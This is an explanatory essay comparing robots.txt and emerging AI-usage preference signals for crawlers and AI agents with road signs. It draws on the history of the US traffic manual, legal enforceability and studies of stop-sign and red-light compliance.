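# Machine-readable permission signals for AI agents on the web, compared with road signs

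## Permission signals on the web and the comparison with road signs

A permission signal is a machine-readable statement by a website's owner about what automated visitors may fetch from the site, how they may use it, or what they may do there. The best-known example is robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a site that lists which paths automated clients may fetch. Site owners now want more from these signals because AI companies collect pages to train models, look pages up to answer questions, and run agents that visit sites on a person's behalf. Permission signals are like stop signs in that they cannot physically force anyone to obey, so compliance depends on something other than the sign itself.

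A regional newspaper might want its articles to appear in search results but not want AI companies to train models on them. It might also be happy to let an AI assistant open and summarize this morning's article on the school budget when a subscriber asks.

Two robots.txt entries cover the first two wishes for OpenAI's products. OpenAI explains in its guide for webmasters that a site can allow OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for ChatGPT's search features, and disallow GPTBot, which gathers pages that may go into training. Both are crawlers, programs that fetch many pages automatically, and each name is a product token, the label a robots.txt rule uses to specify a crawler.

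The third wish needs no entry in robots.txt. When a user's question sends ChatGPT to a page, the request comes from a different program, ChatGPT-User, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to it because a user started the visit. This newspaper is happy to allow such visits, but one that wanted to keep assistants out could write a rule and still have no assurance that OpenAI's software would follow it.

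ChatGPT-User is a user-triggered fetcher, a program that fetches a page because a user's request called for it, not as part of a crawl. Google lists its own user-triggered fetchers and notes that they "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the fetch. One fetches a web address to make a link preview in a chat message. Another, Google-Agent, serves AI agents, which are AI systems that navigate the web and carry out tasks at a user's request, such as reading an article, filling in a form or buying something. The case for ignoring robots.txt is clearer for the link preview, where the program does roughly what the person's browser would have done, than for an agent that works through forty pages on its own.

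### Fetching a page and using it

The newspaper's wishes also concern what happens to an article after it is fetched, but the vocabulary for expressing those wishes is still unsettled. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the subject, but the group has not reached consensus on the draft *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026). The draft defines AI training as using an item to modify the learned parameters of a generative model. Those parameters are the numbers that determine the model's output, so an article used in training can affect answers long afterwards, without another visit to the newspaper's site.

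Grounding means retrieving web content to support an AI system's answer at the time of the question. Google says this lets the model cite sources from after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training material ends. The article serves as input to one answer and leaves the model unchanged. The draft's nearest category, "AI use", covers any item that goes into a generative model as input unless the user provided it directly. Keller and Thomson list as an open issue whether a subscriber who pastes in a link to an article has "directly" provided the article, so it is unclear whether the category fully covers the newspaper's third wish.

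In the draft, "search" covers applications whose main purpose is to select items and send users to them, but not the use of those items to generate summaries. A newspaper that allows search has therefore agreed to links and short excerpts, but not to an AI-written digest above the links.

The robots.txt standard covers only crawling, not how anyone uses the content. Southern (2026), in *Google's Illyes*, reports that Google takes this position. OpenAI works around this limit by giving each use its own crawler name, so a site that disallows GPTBot also refuses to have its content used for training. However, if a site allows both OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot, OpenAI may crawl once and use the result for both search and training.

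Google uses a policy token, a name in robots.txt that stands for a use instead of a particular crawler. Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Google-Extended* how this token, Google-Extended, lets a site refuse both the training of Google's Gemini models and grounding in certain Gemini products without leaving Google Search. If the newspaper wants to refuse training but would welcome a citation in a Gemini answer, it can't use Google-Extended to do so, because the token covers both uses together. Four large AI companies said in October 2026 that they would support a shared token for training alone, though Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the proposal has no official standing at the IETF.

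### Preference, prohibition, access control

A site owner's "keep out" can be a request, a legal ban or a technical barrier. People arguing about AI crawlers regularly switch between these meanings.

A preference is a request, and the rules in robots.txt are preferences. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309), the 2022 standard for the file by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, describes them as rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". The standard also uses the word MUST often, for example where it says that crawlers MUST obey the rules that match their name. In an internet standard, MUST marks what a program has to do to conform. A crawler that ignores robots.txt doesn't conform to RFC 9309, but the standard provides for no further consequence. Keller and Thomson say more directly of their own vocabulary that whoever receives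 a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it.

A legal prohibition comes from a statute, a contract or a court order. It can bind a company even if the site has published no signal, and a site can publish a signal where no prohibition exists. Keller and Thomson intend their vocabulary both for jurisdictions where stating a preference creates legal obligations and for those where it creates none. EU copyright law is the main example of a link between signals and legal prohibitions, because it lets a copyright holder make a rights reservation, a statement that withdraws a work from the general exception for text and data mining. The same line in a file may therefore be only a request to one company and a notice with legal effect to another. A contract can also permit what a signal refuses. If the newspaper has sold one AI developer a license to train on its archive while its robots.txt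 still disallows training for everyone, the license would probably prevail, on Keller and Thomson's account, unless its terms provided otherwise.

An access control is a technical barrier, such as a login or a network block, that stops a visitor whether or not the visitor cooperates. Koster and colleagues recommend access controls for anyone who needs real protection, and give the example of HTTP authentication, in which the server requires credentials before it sends a page. They also warn that robots.txt is public. A newspaper that lists its folder of unpublished drafts there to keep bots away also reveals the folder's location to anyone who reads the file.

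The main reason not to put everything behind a barrier is that it would also block visitors the owner wants. A login across the whole newspaper would stop the training crawler, but it would also stop the search crawler that the newspaper wants, and the subscriber's assistant unless it could log in. An owner who wants only some automated visitors has to make exceptions, which requires identifying who is visiting.

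Road engineers draw the same line between a message and an obstacle. The US national standard for signs, signals and road markings is the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). In the current edition, the Federal Highway Administration (2023) defines a traffic control device by its main purpose, communicating a message to road users. Curbs and speed humps physically restrict a driver's path or speed, so they don't count as traffic control devices, and neither do barriers. A row of concrete posts can close a street even to drivers who can't read a "do not enter" sign.

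Robots.txt asks crawlers to stay out but does not block them, so it is inaccurate to say that a crawler "broke into" a site by ignoring it. The fact that robots.txt is only a request does not settle whether it has legal weight, which depends on the jurisdiction and on what the company running the crawler did with the page.

### The four parts of a working road sign

An effective road sign depends on a uniform design, a legal duty to obey the sign, a way to identify offenders, and a likely penalty. Each has some counterpart on the web, and these four parts organize what follows.

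The Federal Highway Administration treats uniform meaning as vital to a road sign's effectiveness. Drivers recognize a familiar sign faster, and police officers and traffic courts read it the same way drivers do. On the web, RFC 9309 provides a uniform grammar for robots.txt but not uniform crawler names. Crawlers "set their own name", as Koster and colleagues put it, which in practice means that each operator picks one. Cooper describes site owners struggling with an ever-growing list of these names. An owner who wants to refuse AI training crawler by crawler is roughly in the position of a town that has to keep updating its stop signs with the different wording each car maker's cars recognize. The IETF vocabulary is an attempt to define meanings that hold for all crawlers.

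The legal duty to obey a road sign comes from the laws, ordinances or regulations that the MUTCD requires to support every regulatory sign. Florida's *Obedience to and required traffic control devices* (Florida Senate, 2025), for example, requires drivers to follow every official sign or signal that applies to them, unless a police officer directs otherwise. Where the law requires a sign, the state can't enforce the rule against a driver if the sign was out of position or too worn for an ordinarily observant person to read. The web counterpart would be a law that required the operators of crawlers and agents to follow a site's signal, and that specified which signals count and how visible they must be. Whether anything like it exists depends on the place and the use.

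When a driver ignores a sign, the car's license plate leads to its owner. Toll operators already rely on plates this way. The MUTCD describes systems that scan them as cars pass and mail the bill to the owner. A bot also sends a name, in a part of its request called the user-agent header, but its operator can write anything there, and Google cautions that others can fake the names of its fetchers. To check a name, a site can use other information. Google's crawlers can also be identified by the network address a request comes from and the hostname registered for that address, and OpenAI publishes its bots' address ranges. These checks confirm that a visitor calling itself Googlebot is Googlebot. They don't help much with a visitor that presents itself as an ordinary browser, since a list of one company's addresses can't show who is behind all the others.

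In Florida, disobeying a road sign is a noncriminal infraction, punishable as a moving violation. The penalty is small and routine, and a police officer can start the process on the spot. The likelihood of a penalty matters as much as the penalty itself, because a fine can deter only a driver who sees some chance of having to pay it. An operator whose crawler ignores a permission signal might face a network block, a lawsuit or bad publicity. None of these is as routine as a traffic ticket, and the site owner usually has to notice the breach and act on it.

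The standards work addresses only one of the four parts. The charter in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts* excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication, and the auditing of AI training from the working group's scope. A clear and uniform signal may be enough for an operator that wants to comply. Google says that its common crawlers, which serve products such as Search, always respect robots.txt on automatic crawls, and a company with that policy mainly needs to know what the site's owner wants. The other three parts matter for operators who understand the signal but would rather not follow it. Evidence is needed to determine how large that group is and which part would change its behavior.

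### Where the comparison is weakest

Public authorities post most road signs, to keep traffic safe and moving for everybody, whereas private owners post web signals, usually to serve their own interests, and may admit one company's crawler while refusing a competitor's. Some road signs are also posted by private owners, such as those on a shopping center's internal roads. If those roads are open to the public, the MUTCD applies and the owner has to use the same shapes, colors and meanings as on public highways, but website owners have no such requirement.

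It is also somewhat unclear whose wishes a web signal expresses. Florida law presumes that a road sign in roughly the right position was placed there by lawful authority, unless someone produces evidence otherwise. Keller and Thomson allow no comparable presumption for web signals. A preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server, and the server's operators may not hold the rights to everything on it. For example, the newspaper's front-page photograph might belong to a freelancer who would have set a different preference.

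Road signs also differ from some web signals in where violations happen. A driver runs a stop sign at the sign itself, in view of anyone there. A forbidden fetch similarly appears in the site's own server log. But training happens later, on the AI company's computers, and a newspaper's log will look the same whether or not its articles were used to train a model.

Drivers have to pass a test and hold a license, which they can lose. Anyone can write and run a crawler without registering it, and the site it visits may never learn whose it was. The comparison can still accommodate machine visitors, since the MUTCD already counts driving automation systems among the operators that traffic signs address. It is harder to work out who is responsible for the machine. When the subscriber's assistant opens the article on the school budget, the subscriber gave the instruction, but the company that built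 the assistant decided how it would treat robots.txt, so either could plausibly be called the driver.

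## How road signs became uniform and legally binding

In the first years of mass motoring, American road signs were about as uncoordinated as crawler names are now. *Evolution of the MUTCD* (Hawkins, 1992) describes how automobile clubs, local agencies and state highway departments put up signs with little regard for what others used. This did limited harm while cars were slow and drivers stayed close to home, but after the First World War trucking grew and many more people drove on unfamiliar roads.

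In the fall of 1922, three people from Minnesota, Wisconsin and Indiana toured several states to look for a common scheme for road signs. The Mississippi Valley Association of State Highway Departments heard their findings in 1923 and agreed on a plan that gave each kind of danger its own sign shape. Minnesota then published what was probably the first state sign manual, which used the association's shapes but changed the background from white to yellow.

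The American Association of State Highway Officials (AASHO) then published a national manual for rural roads in 1927, and the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety published one for cities in 1930. The manuals agreed on most signs but differed on the stop sign's colors and the minimum sign size. The two bodies then formed a joint committee, which first met in 1932. Hawkins recounts that the committee expected little more than an editing job, but it ended up relying on visibility experiments by the federal Bureau of Public Roads. It finished the first MUTCD in 1935.

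The 1935 manual was a national standard that no state had to follow, but a state could make it binding through its own law. Minnesota did so early, publishing a manual in 1939 under its 1937 traffic act, according to the state transportation department's *History of the MN Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*.

Federal pressure to follow the manual began with highway funding. In 1961 the Bureau of Public Roads required every traffic control device on federal-aid highways to conform to the manual's new edition, and Hawkins identifies this as the first link between the manual and federal highway funds. The new edition also removed many of the alternatives that its predecessor had allowed. The Highway Safety Act of 1966, passed 31 years after the national standard, gave the transportation secretary the authority to require "substantial conformance" on public roads in every state, as the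 Federal Highway Administration explains.

Even with a mandate, it was hard to keep everyone on the same version of the manual. The Federal Highway Administration issued eight volumes of changes and rulings between 1971 and 1977 and gave them free to anyone who asked, but by one estimate only 20 percent of the manual's owners received them all. The agency published the 1978 edition in loose-leaf form so that owners could swap pages. More than 85,000 copies went out, but fewer than 20,000 people subscribed to the updates.

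### How long the stop sign took

Detroit installed the first stop sign in 1915. The octagon came in 1923 and stayed, but the colors kept changing until 1954.

| Year | Who set the design | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | Mississippi Valley association | Octagon, black on white |
| 1924 | AASHO | Octagon, black on yellow |
| 1924 | National Conference on Street and Highway Safety | White on red, no shape given |
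| 1927 | AASHO's rural manual | Octagon, black on yellow |
| 1930 | National Conference's urban manual | Octagon, red on yellow |
| 1935 | First MUTCD | Octagon, black or red on yellow |
| 1954 | Revision of the 1948 MUTCD | Octagon, white on red |

The 1923 plan reserved round and octagonal signs for the greatest dangers, partly because of the cost of cutting metal. Those shapes needed the most cutting and wasted the most material, and the greatest dangers would need the fewest signs.

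The stop sign's color depended on the paint available. AASHO rejected red in 1924 because signs had no lighting or reflective surface, and red didn't stand out enough in headlights. The safety conference still recommended a red stop sign that year. The 1935 manual postponed the decision by allowing either black or red letters on yellow. According to Hawkins, the sign changed to red in 1954 mainly because red finishes that wouldn't fade had become available. Traffic engineers also wanted to get rid of the many center panels that people had added to make the yellow sign readable at night.

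People had agreed for decades on what a stop sign meant. Its appearance stayed unsettled at least partly because no suitable material was available, a problem that committees could not have solved by negotiation.

### From federal regulation to traffic ticket

The federal rules bind the governments that put up signs, not drivers. Several layers of law connect the manual to a driver's ticket.

Under the U.S. Code, signs on federally funded highway projects need approval from the state's transportation department, with the federal transportation secretary's agreement. *Traffic Control Devices on Federal-Aid and Other Streets and Highways*, a regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, makes the MUTCD the national standard for any street, highway or bicycle trail open to public travel.

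Each state then adopts the national manual as it stands, adopts it with a state supplement, or writes its own manual. A state that writes its own text must include every "Standard" statement, which uses the word "shall". It can leave out a "Guidance" statement, which uses "should", if it gives a satisfactory reason. The Federal Highway Administration's office in the state reviews the result for substantial conformance.

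State vehicle codes, such as the Florida statute or New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, require drivers to obey road signs. A driver who runs a stop sign in Albany therefore violates New York law, not the federal regulation.

Because the duty to obey covers only official and properly placed signs, a driver can contest a ticket by arguing that the sign didn't qualify. Michael McNamara did this in Bowling Green, Ohio, after being ticketed at a stop sign he said he hadn't seen. Both sides agreed that the sign was 5 feet 11 inches above the ground, while Ohio's manual required at least 7 feet in that type of district. The appeals court vacated his conviction in 1999. In *City of Bowling Green v. McNamara* (available on FindLaw), the court interpreted the statute as requiring a sign to be both legible and in the proper position, though it acknowledged that some other Ohio courts had been less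 strict.

The driver usually has to raise the problem. Under another Ohio decision in the Caselaw Access Project, an archive of court opinions, the court infers that a sign was lawfully placed once the prosecution shows that it stood at the location, much as under the Florida statute. If the driver then offers evidence against that inference, the prosecution has to prove that the sign complied with the state manual.

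Delaware's code, as quoted by the University of Delaware, makes a traffic device that violates the state manual "unofficial, unauthorized and unenforceable". The transportation department's own experiments are exempt. Tickets written at a homemade stop sign may not hold up in court, which gives towns a reason to follow the manual that is unrelated to federal money.

States also act against unauthorized signs. *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1114* (Public.Law, 2014) prohibits displaying, on or in view of a highway, an unauthorized sign that imitates an official one or is meant to direct traffic. It makes such a sign a public nuisance, which any police officer or public authority may remove without notice. An automobile club that put up its own road signs today, as clubs did in the 1910s, would be breaking this law. On the web, by contrast, anyone can invent and publish a permission signal,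 and no authority takes down the ones that crawlers don't recognize.

### Who met the 2026 deadline

The Federal Highway Administration released the MUTCD's current edition, the 11th, on December 19, 2023. It took effect on January 18, 2024, and states had two years from then to adopt it.

Texas met the deadline. Its transportation commission adopted a new state manual on November 13, 2025, effective on the day of the deadline, according to TxDOT's *Texas Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices Compliance*. Minnesota scheduled its adoption for the day of the deadline too (MnDOT, 2025). For most other states, the public record doesn't show whether they met the deadline.

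*The 11th edition of the MUTCD, two years later*, by the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), covers the 31 states where NACTO has members. It counts 10 that adopted the national manual directly, 13 that added a supplement and 8 that wrote their own. NACTO also complains that there is "no way to know which states are in substantial compliance", because the Federal Highway Administration doesn't publish each state's progress. The agency had said in *MUTCDs & Traffic Control Devices Information by State* that it would update its adoption page when the two years were up.

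*State MUTCD Adoption* (2026), dated June 4 and published by the transportation consultancy Kittelson, lists 21 states taking the national manual, 19 using it with a supplement and 10 writing their own. These are the routes states intend to take, and the list gives no adoption dates. Kittelson notes that some states were still finalizing theirs, which suggests at least a few were months late. It is a little surprising that, in a system famous for uniformity, it is hard to find out which states are following the current version.

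States will probably find it harder to keep up with new editions, because Congress now requires an update at least every four years. Seven weeks after the deadline, the Federal Highway Administration issued technical corrections in *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), and NACTO expects the next full update to be due in December 2027. A state that takes the full two years to adopt each edition could spend half of every four-year cycle on the old one.

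### Warrants

The manual also limits when an authority should install a device at all. Traffic engineers call the conditions that justify a device "warrants".

The 1935 manual had the first useful warrants, or criteria for installing traffic signals. The traffic-volume warrant for a fixed-time signal required at least 1,000 vehicles an hour to enter the intersection for eight hours, including at least 250 an hour from the minor street. The minor street also had to carry enough of the traffic to need the green light for at least a quarter of each cycle. Other warrants covered heavy pedestrian traffic and accident hazards.

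California's current manual has nine signal warrants, including ones for school crossings, crash experience and intersections near a railroad crossing. Caltrans (2026) specifies that meeting a warrant doesn't by itself require anyone to install a signal, but that an agency should not install one unless at least one of the manual's conditions holds. Engineers should also consider alternatives to a signal first.

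Warrants restrain the authority that wants to give an order, because the manual requires the engineer to have a reason for a sign. Studies of driver behavior would have to show whether drivers obey a sign more readily when they can see that reason. The IETF standardized robots.txt without any such requirement, so a site owner can disallow every crawler from every page for no reason. A crawler operator who encounters a blanket refusal often can't tell whether the owner thought about it or copied the file from a template.

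### Who paid, who could refuse, and how much variation survived

Public road agencies have mostly limited the cost of new signs by replacing old ones only as they wore out. To save metal and paint, the wartime edition of 1942 explicitly exempted signs already standing and those installed from existing stock from its changes.

The same approach kept the cost of the 11th edition low. The Federal Highway Administration's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023) estimates it at $59.7 million nationally over ten years, in 2020 dollars. The estimate covers administration and training plus six of the nine revisions with measurable costs, so the true figure is somewhat higher. Only four provisions in the new edition have their own compliance dates, including a five-year limit for posting warnings ahead of low bridges. For most of the rest, the agency assumed states would replace devices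 at the end of their service life. States can also claim federal reimbursement for what they spend on federal-aid projects.

States have had little formal room to refuse the manual since the 1960s. A state can keep a nonconforming rule if one of its own laws required it before January 16, 2007, and if federal reviewers find no safety concern. Under the regulation, this exception is meant to let such laws be amended over time. The regulation sets no fine for adopting the manual late. The pressure to adopt it comes from road construction, because a federal-aid project can't open for unrestricted use until its signs and signals are in place, and these have to conform to the manual.

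Owners of private roads have more freedom. The standard doesn't cover parking lots or roads inside gated properties that restrict access at all times. Even for the shopping-center roads it covers, the Federal Highway Administration told states in 2006 that they didn't have to police compliance, and "encouraged" the owners to comply. This is the road arrangement closest to a web standard, since the rules are public and uniform but owners can more or less choose whether to follow them.

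Some variation remains even among states that have gone through the formal process. Texas added a provision against crosswalk art to its final manual in November 2025, after the public comment period, although the national edition explicitly allows art on asphalt. NACTO, which represents cities and opposes the provision, calls it inconsistent with other states' manuals. Substantial conformance seems to allow differences that a driver could notice, though probably not ones that would make a driver misread a stop sign.

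### Europe's treaties and Britain's change of system

European drivers were crossing national and language borders early on, so their governments agreed on signs by treaty and relied on symbols. A convention signed in Paris in 1909 set four danger symbols, for an uneven road, a bend, a crossroads and a level crossing. A 1931 convention in Geneva sorted signs by shape, with triangles for danger, circles for orders and rectangles for information, and a 1949 protocol developed that scheme. The Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals followed in 1968 and came into force in 1978.

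The Vienna Convention binds only the countries that join it, and the United States has not. A member gets fifteen years to replace signs that don't fit the system, but four years to deal with signs that look like the convention's but mean something else. The shorter limit makes sense because a familiar sign with a different meaning can mislead a foreign driver, rather than just puzzle them as an unfamiliar sign would.

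The convention also accepts two designs for some signs where countries' practices had already differed. Members can warn of danger with a red-bordered triangle or a yellow diamond like the American one. For stop signs, they can use the red octagon or a red-bordered circle with a triangle inside.

Britain had its own road signs, many of which relied on words. In 1963 a government committee under Sir Walter Worboys recommended a new system, and regulations based on its report took effect at the start of 1965. Jock Kinneir and Margaret Calvert designed the new signs, which followed European practice in conveying most of their meaning through shapes and symbols. "Stop" replaced "Halt" on a circular sign, and an octagonal sign replaced the circular one in 1975. Highway authorities took years to replace the old signs, and old fingerposts still stand on some country roads.

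Two large systems still coexist, probably because each had spread across a continent before anyone seriously tried to merge them, and each works for the people who grew up with it. American road agencies would have to pay to switch to the Vienna signs, while much of the benefit would go to visitors. Signs with English words also cause less trouble in the United States, where most drivers read English, than they would on a road from France into Germany.

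The systems have still borrowed from each other. American engineers designing a yield sign in the early 1950s first favored a keystone shape, but adopted the triangle that Europe already used. Hawkins calls this probably the first concession to international uniformity. The 1971 MUTCD added many symbols, also for international uniformity, with small plaques underneath to explain them to drivers. States could keep the old word signs as an alternative.

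## What made drivers obey road signs

By the late 1980s, the American stop sign had looked the same for more than thirty years, and state vehicle codes required drivers to obey it. Yet the Federal Highway Administration's *Motorist Compliance With Standard Traffic Control Devices* (1989) reported that 68 percent of the 31,212 vehicles observed at 142 sites with stop signs never stopped completely.

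Most drivers who stopped had little choice, since cross traffic held up 8,236 of the 10,102 vehicles that stopped. Of the 22,976 vehicles that cross traffic did not hold up, about 8 percent made a full stop. Drivers also stopped more often where the cross street was busier. About 74 percent failed to stop where it carried up to 300 vehicles an hour, compared with 50 to 56 percent where it carried more than 900. The Virginia Transportation Research Council reported similar behavior in 1977, citing national research in which 1 to 9 percent of vehicles at two-way stop signs made a voluntary full stop during peak hours.

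These figures count a rolling stop as disobedience, which it legally is. Basulto-Elias, Hallmark and colleagues (2023), in *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults*, separated rolling stops from outright failures to stop. They put cameras and sensors in the cars of 68 drivers aged 65 to 90 in Omaha, Nebraska, and examined 2,596 approaches to stop signs. The drivers stopped fully on 37 percent of them. On all but 12 of the rest, they braked to under five miles an hour and rolled through. The compliance rate was therefore 37 percent counting only full stops, or more than 99 percent counting rolling stops as well. These drivers were older than average and had agreed to the recording, so they may have been unusually careful.

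### Uniformity and good reasons

None of these field studies isolates the effect of uniformity on obedience. That would require comparing standard and non-standard signs at comparable intersections with the same law and the same policing.

Full stops at stop signs became rarer during the decades when the sign became uniform and the national manual became binding. In earlier counts collected by the Federal Highway Administration, the share of vehicles that stopped fully fell from 47 percent in 1931 to 20 percent in 1960 and 12 percent in 1977. The agency's own count in 1988 was 33 percent. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different methods, and part of the decline probably came from better gearboxes, which made it easier to keep rolling. Uniformity almost certainly didn't cause the decline, but it clearly wasn't enough to make most drivers stop fully.

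Drivers recognize uniform signs faster, but this can improve obedience only among those who would obey a sign if they noticed it. In one experiment reviewed by Federal Highway Administration researchers, people drove a 160-mile route with instructions to drive as safely as possible and name every type of traffic sign they saw. They reported about 97 percent of the signs and committed no violations. The experimenters concluded that signs often fail because drivers have too little motivation to obey them. However, people told to look for signs are more alert than commuters, and the experiment did not compare familiar signs with unfamiliar ones.

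Uniformity can also mean using signs consistently, so that the same number warns of the same danger everywhere. The Federal Highway Administration tested this on 14 curves with advisory (recommended) speeds. Most of the signs were appropriate, but some that advised 10 or 15 miles an hour were much too cautious. A driver who comfortably takes a "15" curve at 25 has some reason to discount the next sign. Drivers often exceeded advisory speeds. At 113 locations, they averaged 37.6 miles an hour on curves where the signs advised an average of 31.3. The agency thought the inconsistency was "possibly" one reason.

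In the agency's interviews, which included people with many violations, drivers mostly talked about whether a rule made sense. A major reason they gave for disobeying a sign or signal was that it seemed unreasonable, for example because it was too restrictive or poorly placed. The chance of being caught also mattered, but less. People may give a more flattering reason than the real one, but the field counts also showed drivers stopping more often when they could see a reason to.

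Drivers should then be less likely to obey stop signs that don't meet the manual's warrants, and some evidence suggests they are. The Virginia Transportation Research Council found that authorities had often installed four-way stops because of public demand or political pressure. Reported rates of failure to stop at four-way signs averaged 17 percent in residential areas and 9 percent in commercial ones. Residential streets also have less traffic, so the missing warrant may not explain the difference. Kittelson's *Traffic Study Citations Referenced in Stop Sign Myth Buster Research* (2024) summarizes a review of more than 70 papers, which found that multiway stops in residential areas don't control speed except under very limited conditions.

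Traffic engineers often claim that too many stop signs teach drivers to disrespect all of them. *Guidelines for Removal of Traffic Control Devices in Rural Areas* (Souleyrette, Tenges and colleagues, 2005) tested this claim with ten years of crash records from 6,846 unpaved rural intersections in Iowa. Counties that used stop signs excessively did not have worse crash records at their signed intersections. But the researchers inferred obedience from crashes instead of watching drivers. About 92 percent of the intersections had no crash in ten years, so drivers could have ignored many signs without affecting the results.

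Other drivers' behavior also matters. Scoop's *Research shows drivers mimic bad stop sign behavior* summarizes a New Zealand study by Andrew Gilbey, in which drivers were less likely to stop if the car ahead hadn't stopped, but a car that did stop made no difference. In Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern*, Gilbey said this looked like conscious decision making, since people who copied automatically would copy good behavior too. He expects obedience to get worse as more drivers set a bad example. The American counts don't show a steady collapse, but they are too inconsistent to rule it out.

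### What cameras did to violations

Red-light cameras are useful for studying enforcement because they change a driver's chance of getting a ticket but not the traffic light or the duty to stop.

Oxnard, California, began issuing red light camera tickets in July 1997, after a month of photographing violators without fining them. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the penalties included a $271 fine and a point on the driver's record. In *Evaluation of red light camera enforcement in Oxnard, California*, Retting, Williams and colleagues (1999) measured violations at nine intersections with cameras, three without them and two control sites. Several months after enforcement began, the violation rate had fallen by about 42 percent overall. It also fell at intersections without cameras, an effect called spillover. The city had posted its warning signs at the main entrances to town,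 so drivers may not have known which intersections had cameras.

In 2005, Virginia's legislature let the law that permitted red-light cameras expire. An earlier study of one Virginia city had found that red-light running fell by 67 percent in the eight months after cameras arrived. *Turning off the cameras* (Porter, Johnson and Bland, 2013) reports more than 2,700 observations at the same intersections and at control sites. The rate of red-light running nearly tripled immediately after the law expired. A year later it had more than quadrupled, matching the rate at intersections that never had cameras. Driver characteristics didn't explain the change. Running a red light was illegal throughout, so the legal duty and the uniform signal were not enough to keep violations down. The years of enforcement hadn't created a lasting habit either.

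Few controlled studies have counted violations. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (Cohn, Kakar and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 38 studies of cameras, and only three counted violations. Those three found reductions of 44, 47 and 61 percent, though the 47 percent reduction was not statistically significant. Results for speed cameras are similar but more varied. *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic crashes, injuries and deaths?*, a Cochrane review of 35 studies, found that cameras cut the share of vehicles speeding by 14 to 65 percent. The reviewers rated the studies as moderate in quality at best and considered them too different to combine into one estimate.

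Authorities can also reduce violations without punishing anyone. Cohn and colleagues cite a study in which longer yellow lights were associated with a 36 percent drop in red-light violations, nearly as large as the effect of Oxnard's cameras. Some drivers who run a red light are too close to stop safely when the yellow appears, and a longer yellow gives them time to clear the intersection. The Federal Highway Administration found that drivers ran fewer red lights at peak hours when engineers shortened the signal cycle, which reduced the average wait.

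### Why fewer violations may not mean fewer crashes

A camera can succeed at making drivers stop without making an intersection safer. Most red-light violations happen in the first moments after the light changes, before cross traffic has started to move, so preventing them may prevent few collisions. Cameras also make some drivers brake when they would otherwise have continued, and the car behind may hit them. When Cohn and colleagues combined the crash studies, they found this trade:

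| Type of crash | Change with cameras | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 2 percent fewer | 9 percent fewer to 7 percent more |
| All injury crashes | 20 percent fewer | 32 to 5 percent fewer |
| Right-angle crashes | 24 percent fewer | 35 to 10 percent fewer |
| Right-angle injury crashes | 29 percent fewer | 42 to 14 percent fewer |
| Rear-end crashes | 19 percent more | 9 to 31 percent more |
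| Rear-end injury crashes | 1 percent fewer | 20 percent fewer to 23 percent more |

These figures suggest that cameras barely change the number of crashes but make them less harmful. Retting and Kyrychenko (2002) found a similar pattern in *Reductions in injury crashes associated with red light camera enforcement in Oxnard*, which compared Oxnard's crashes with those in three other cities. Crashes at intersections with traffic lights fell by 7 percent, but injury crashes fell by 29 percent.

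Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, doubt that even injuries fell because of cameras. They argue that the way cities chose camera sites biased many earlier studies. If an intersection that usually has eight crashes a year gets a camera after a year with fourteen, the count will probably fall the next year with or without the camera, because fourteen was unusual. This effect, called regression to the mean, makes cameras look more effective than they are. Cohn and colleagues found that studies that allowed for it tended to report smaller reductions in right-angle injury crashes.

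Gallagher and Fisher largely avoided this problem by studying Houston, where residents voted narrowly in November 2010 to ban the city's cameras. The police and the mayor's office opposed the ban, but the city immediately switched off the cameras at all 66 intersections, regardless of whether a particular intersection had just had a good or bad year. Using police records from 2003 to 2014, Gallagher and Fisher compared the change at these intersections with the change at similar Houston intersections that had never had cameras.

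After the cameras went off, right-angle and other angle crashes rose by 26 percent, while all other crashes fell by 18 percent. Neither the 3 percent fall in total crashes nor the change in injury crashes was statistically significant. When Gallagher and Fisher used Dallas's camera intersections as the comparison instead, they got the same main results.

The cameras could still have affected their control sites. Drivers who avoided camera intersections might have added traffic, and therefore crashes, to the control sites, which would make the cameras look more effective than they were. Gallagher and Fisher found signs of a small shift of this kind. But if the cameras made drivers more careful all over Houston, a spillover like Oxnard's, the camera intersections would differ less from the control sites and the study would understate the cameras' effect.

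Other studies of the same city were more favorable to cameras. *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras* (Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein) estimated that a single camera reduced collisions at an intersection by almost 30 percent. *Effects of red light running camera systems installation and then deactivation* (Ko, Geedipally and colleagues, 2017) found that crashes caused by red-light running at 48 intersections fell by 37 percent after cameras were installed and rose by 20 percent after they were turned off. That result is compatible with Gallagher and Fisher's because it leaves out most of the rear-end crashes that cameras may cause.

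The best evidence that red light cameras improve safety comes from fatal crashes. Hu and Cicchino (2017), in *Effects of turning on and off red light cameras on fatal crashes*, compared 57 large American cities that introduced cameras with 33 that had none. The rate of fatal crashes from red-light running was 21 percent lower than expected without cameras, and the rate of all fatal crashes at intersections with traffic lights was 14 percent lower. In 14 cities that ended their programs between 2010 and 2014, the same rates were 30 and 16 percent higher than expected. Across all 19 cities that ended programs, including some that did so just before the 2008 recession, the increases were smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers thought the recession might have distorted the wider comparison, which is plausible, but the larger increases are less certain because they depend on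 leaving out five cities.

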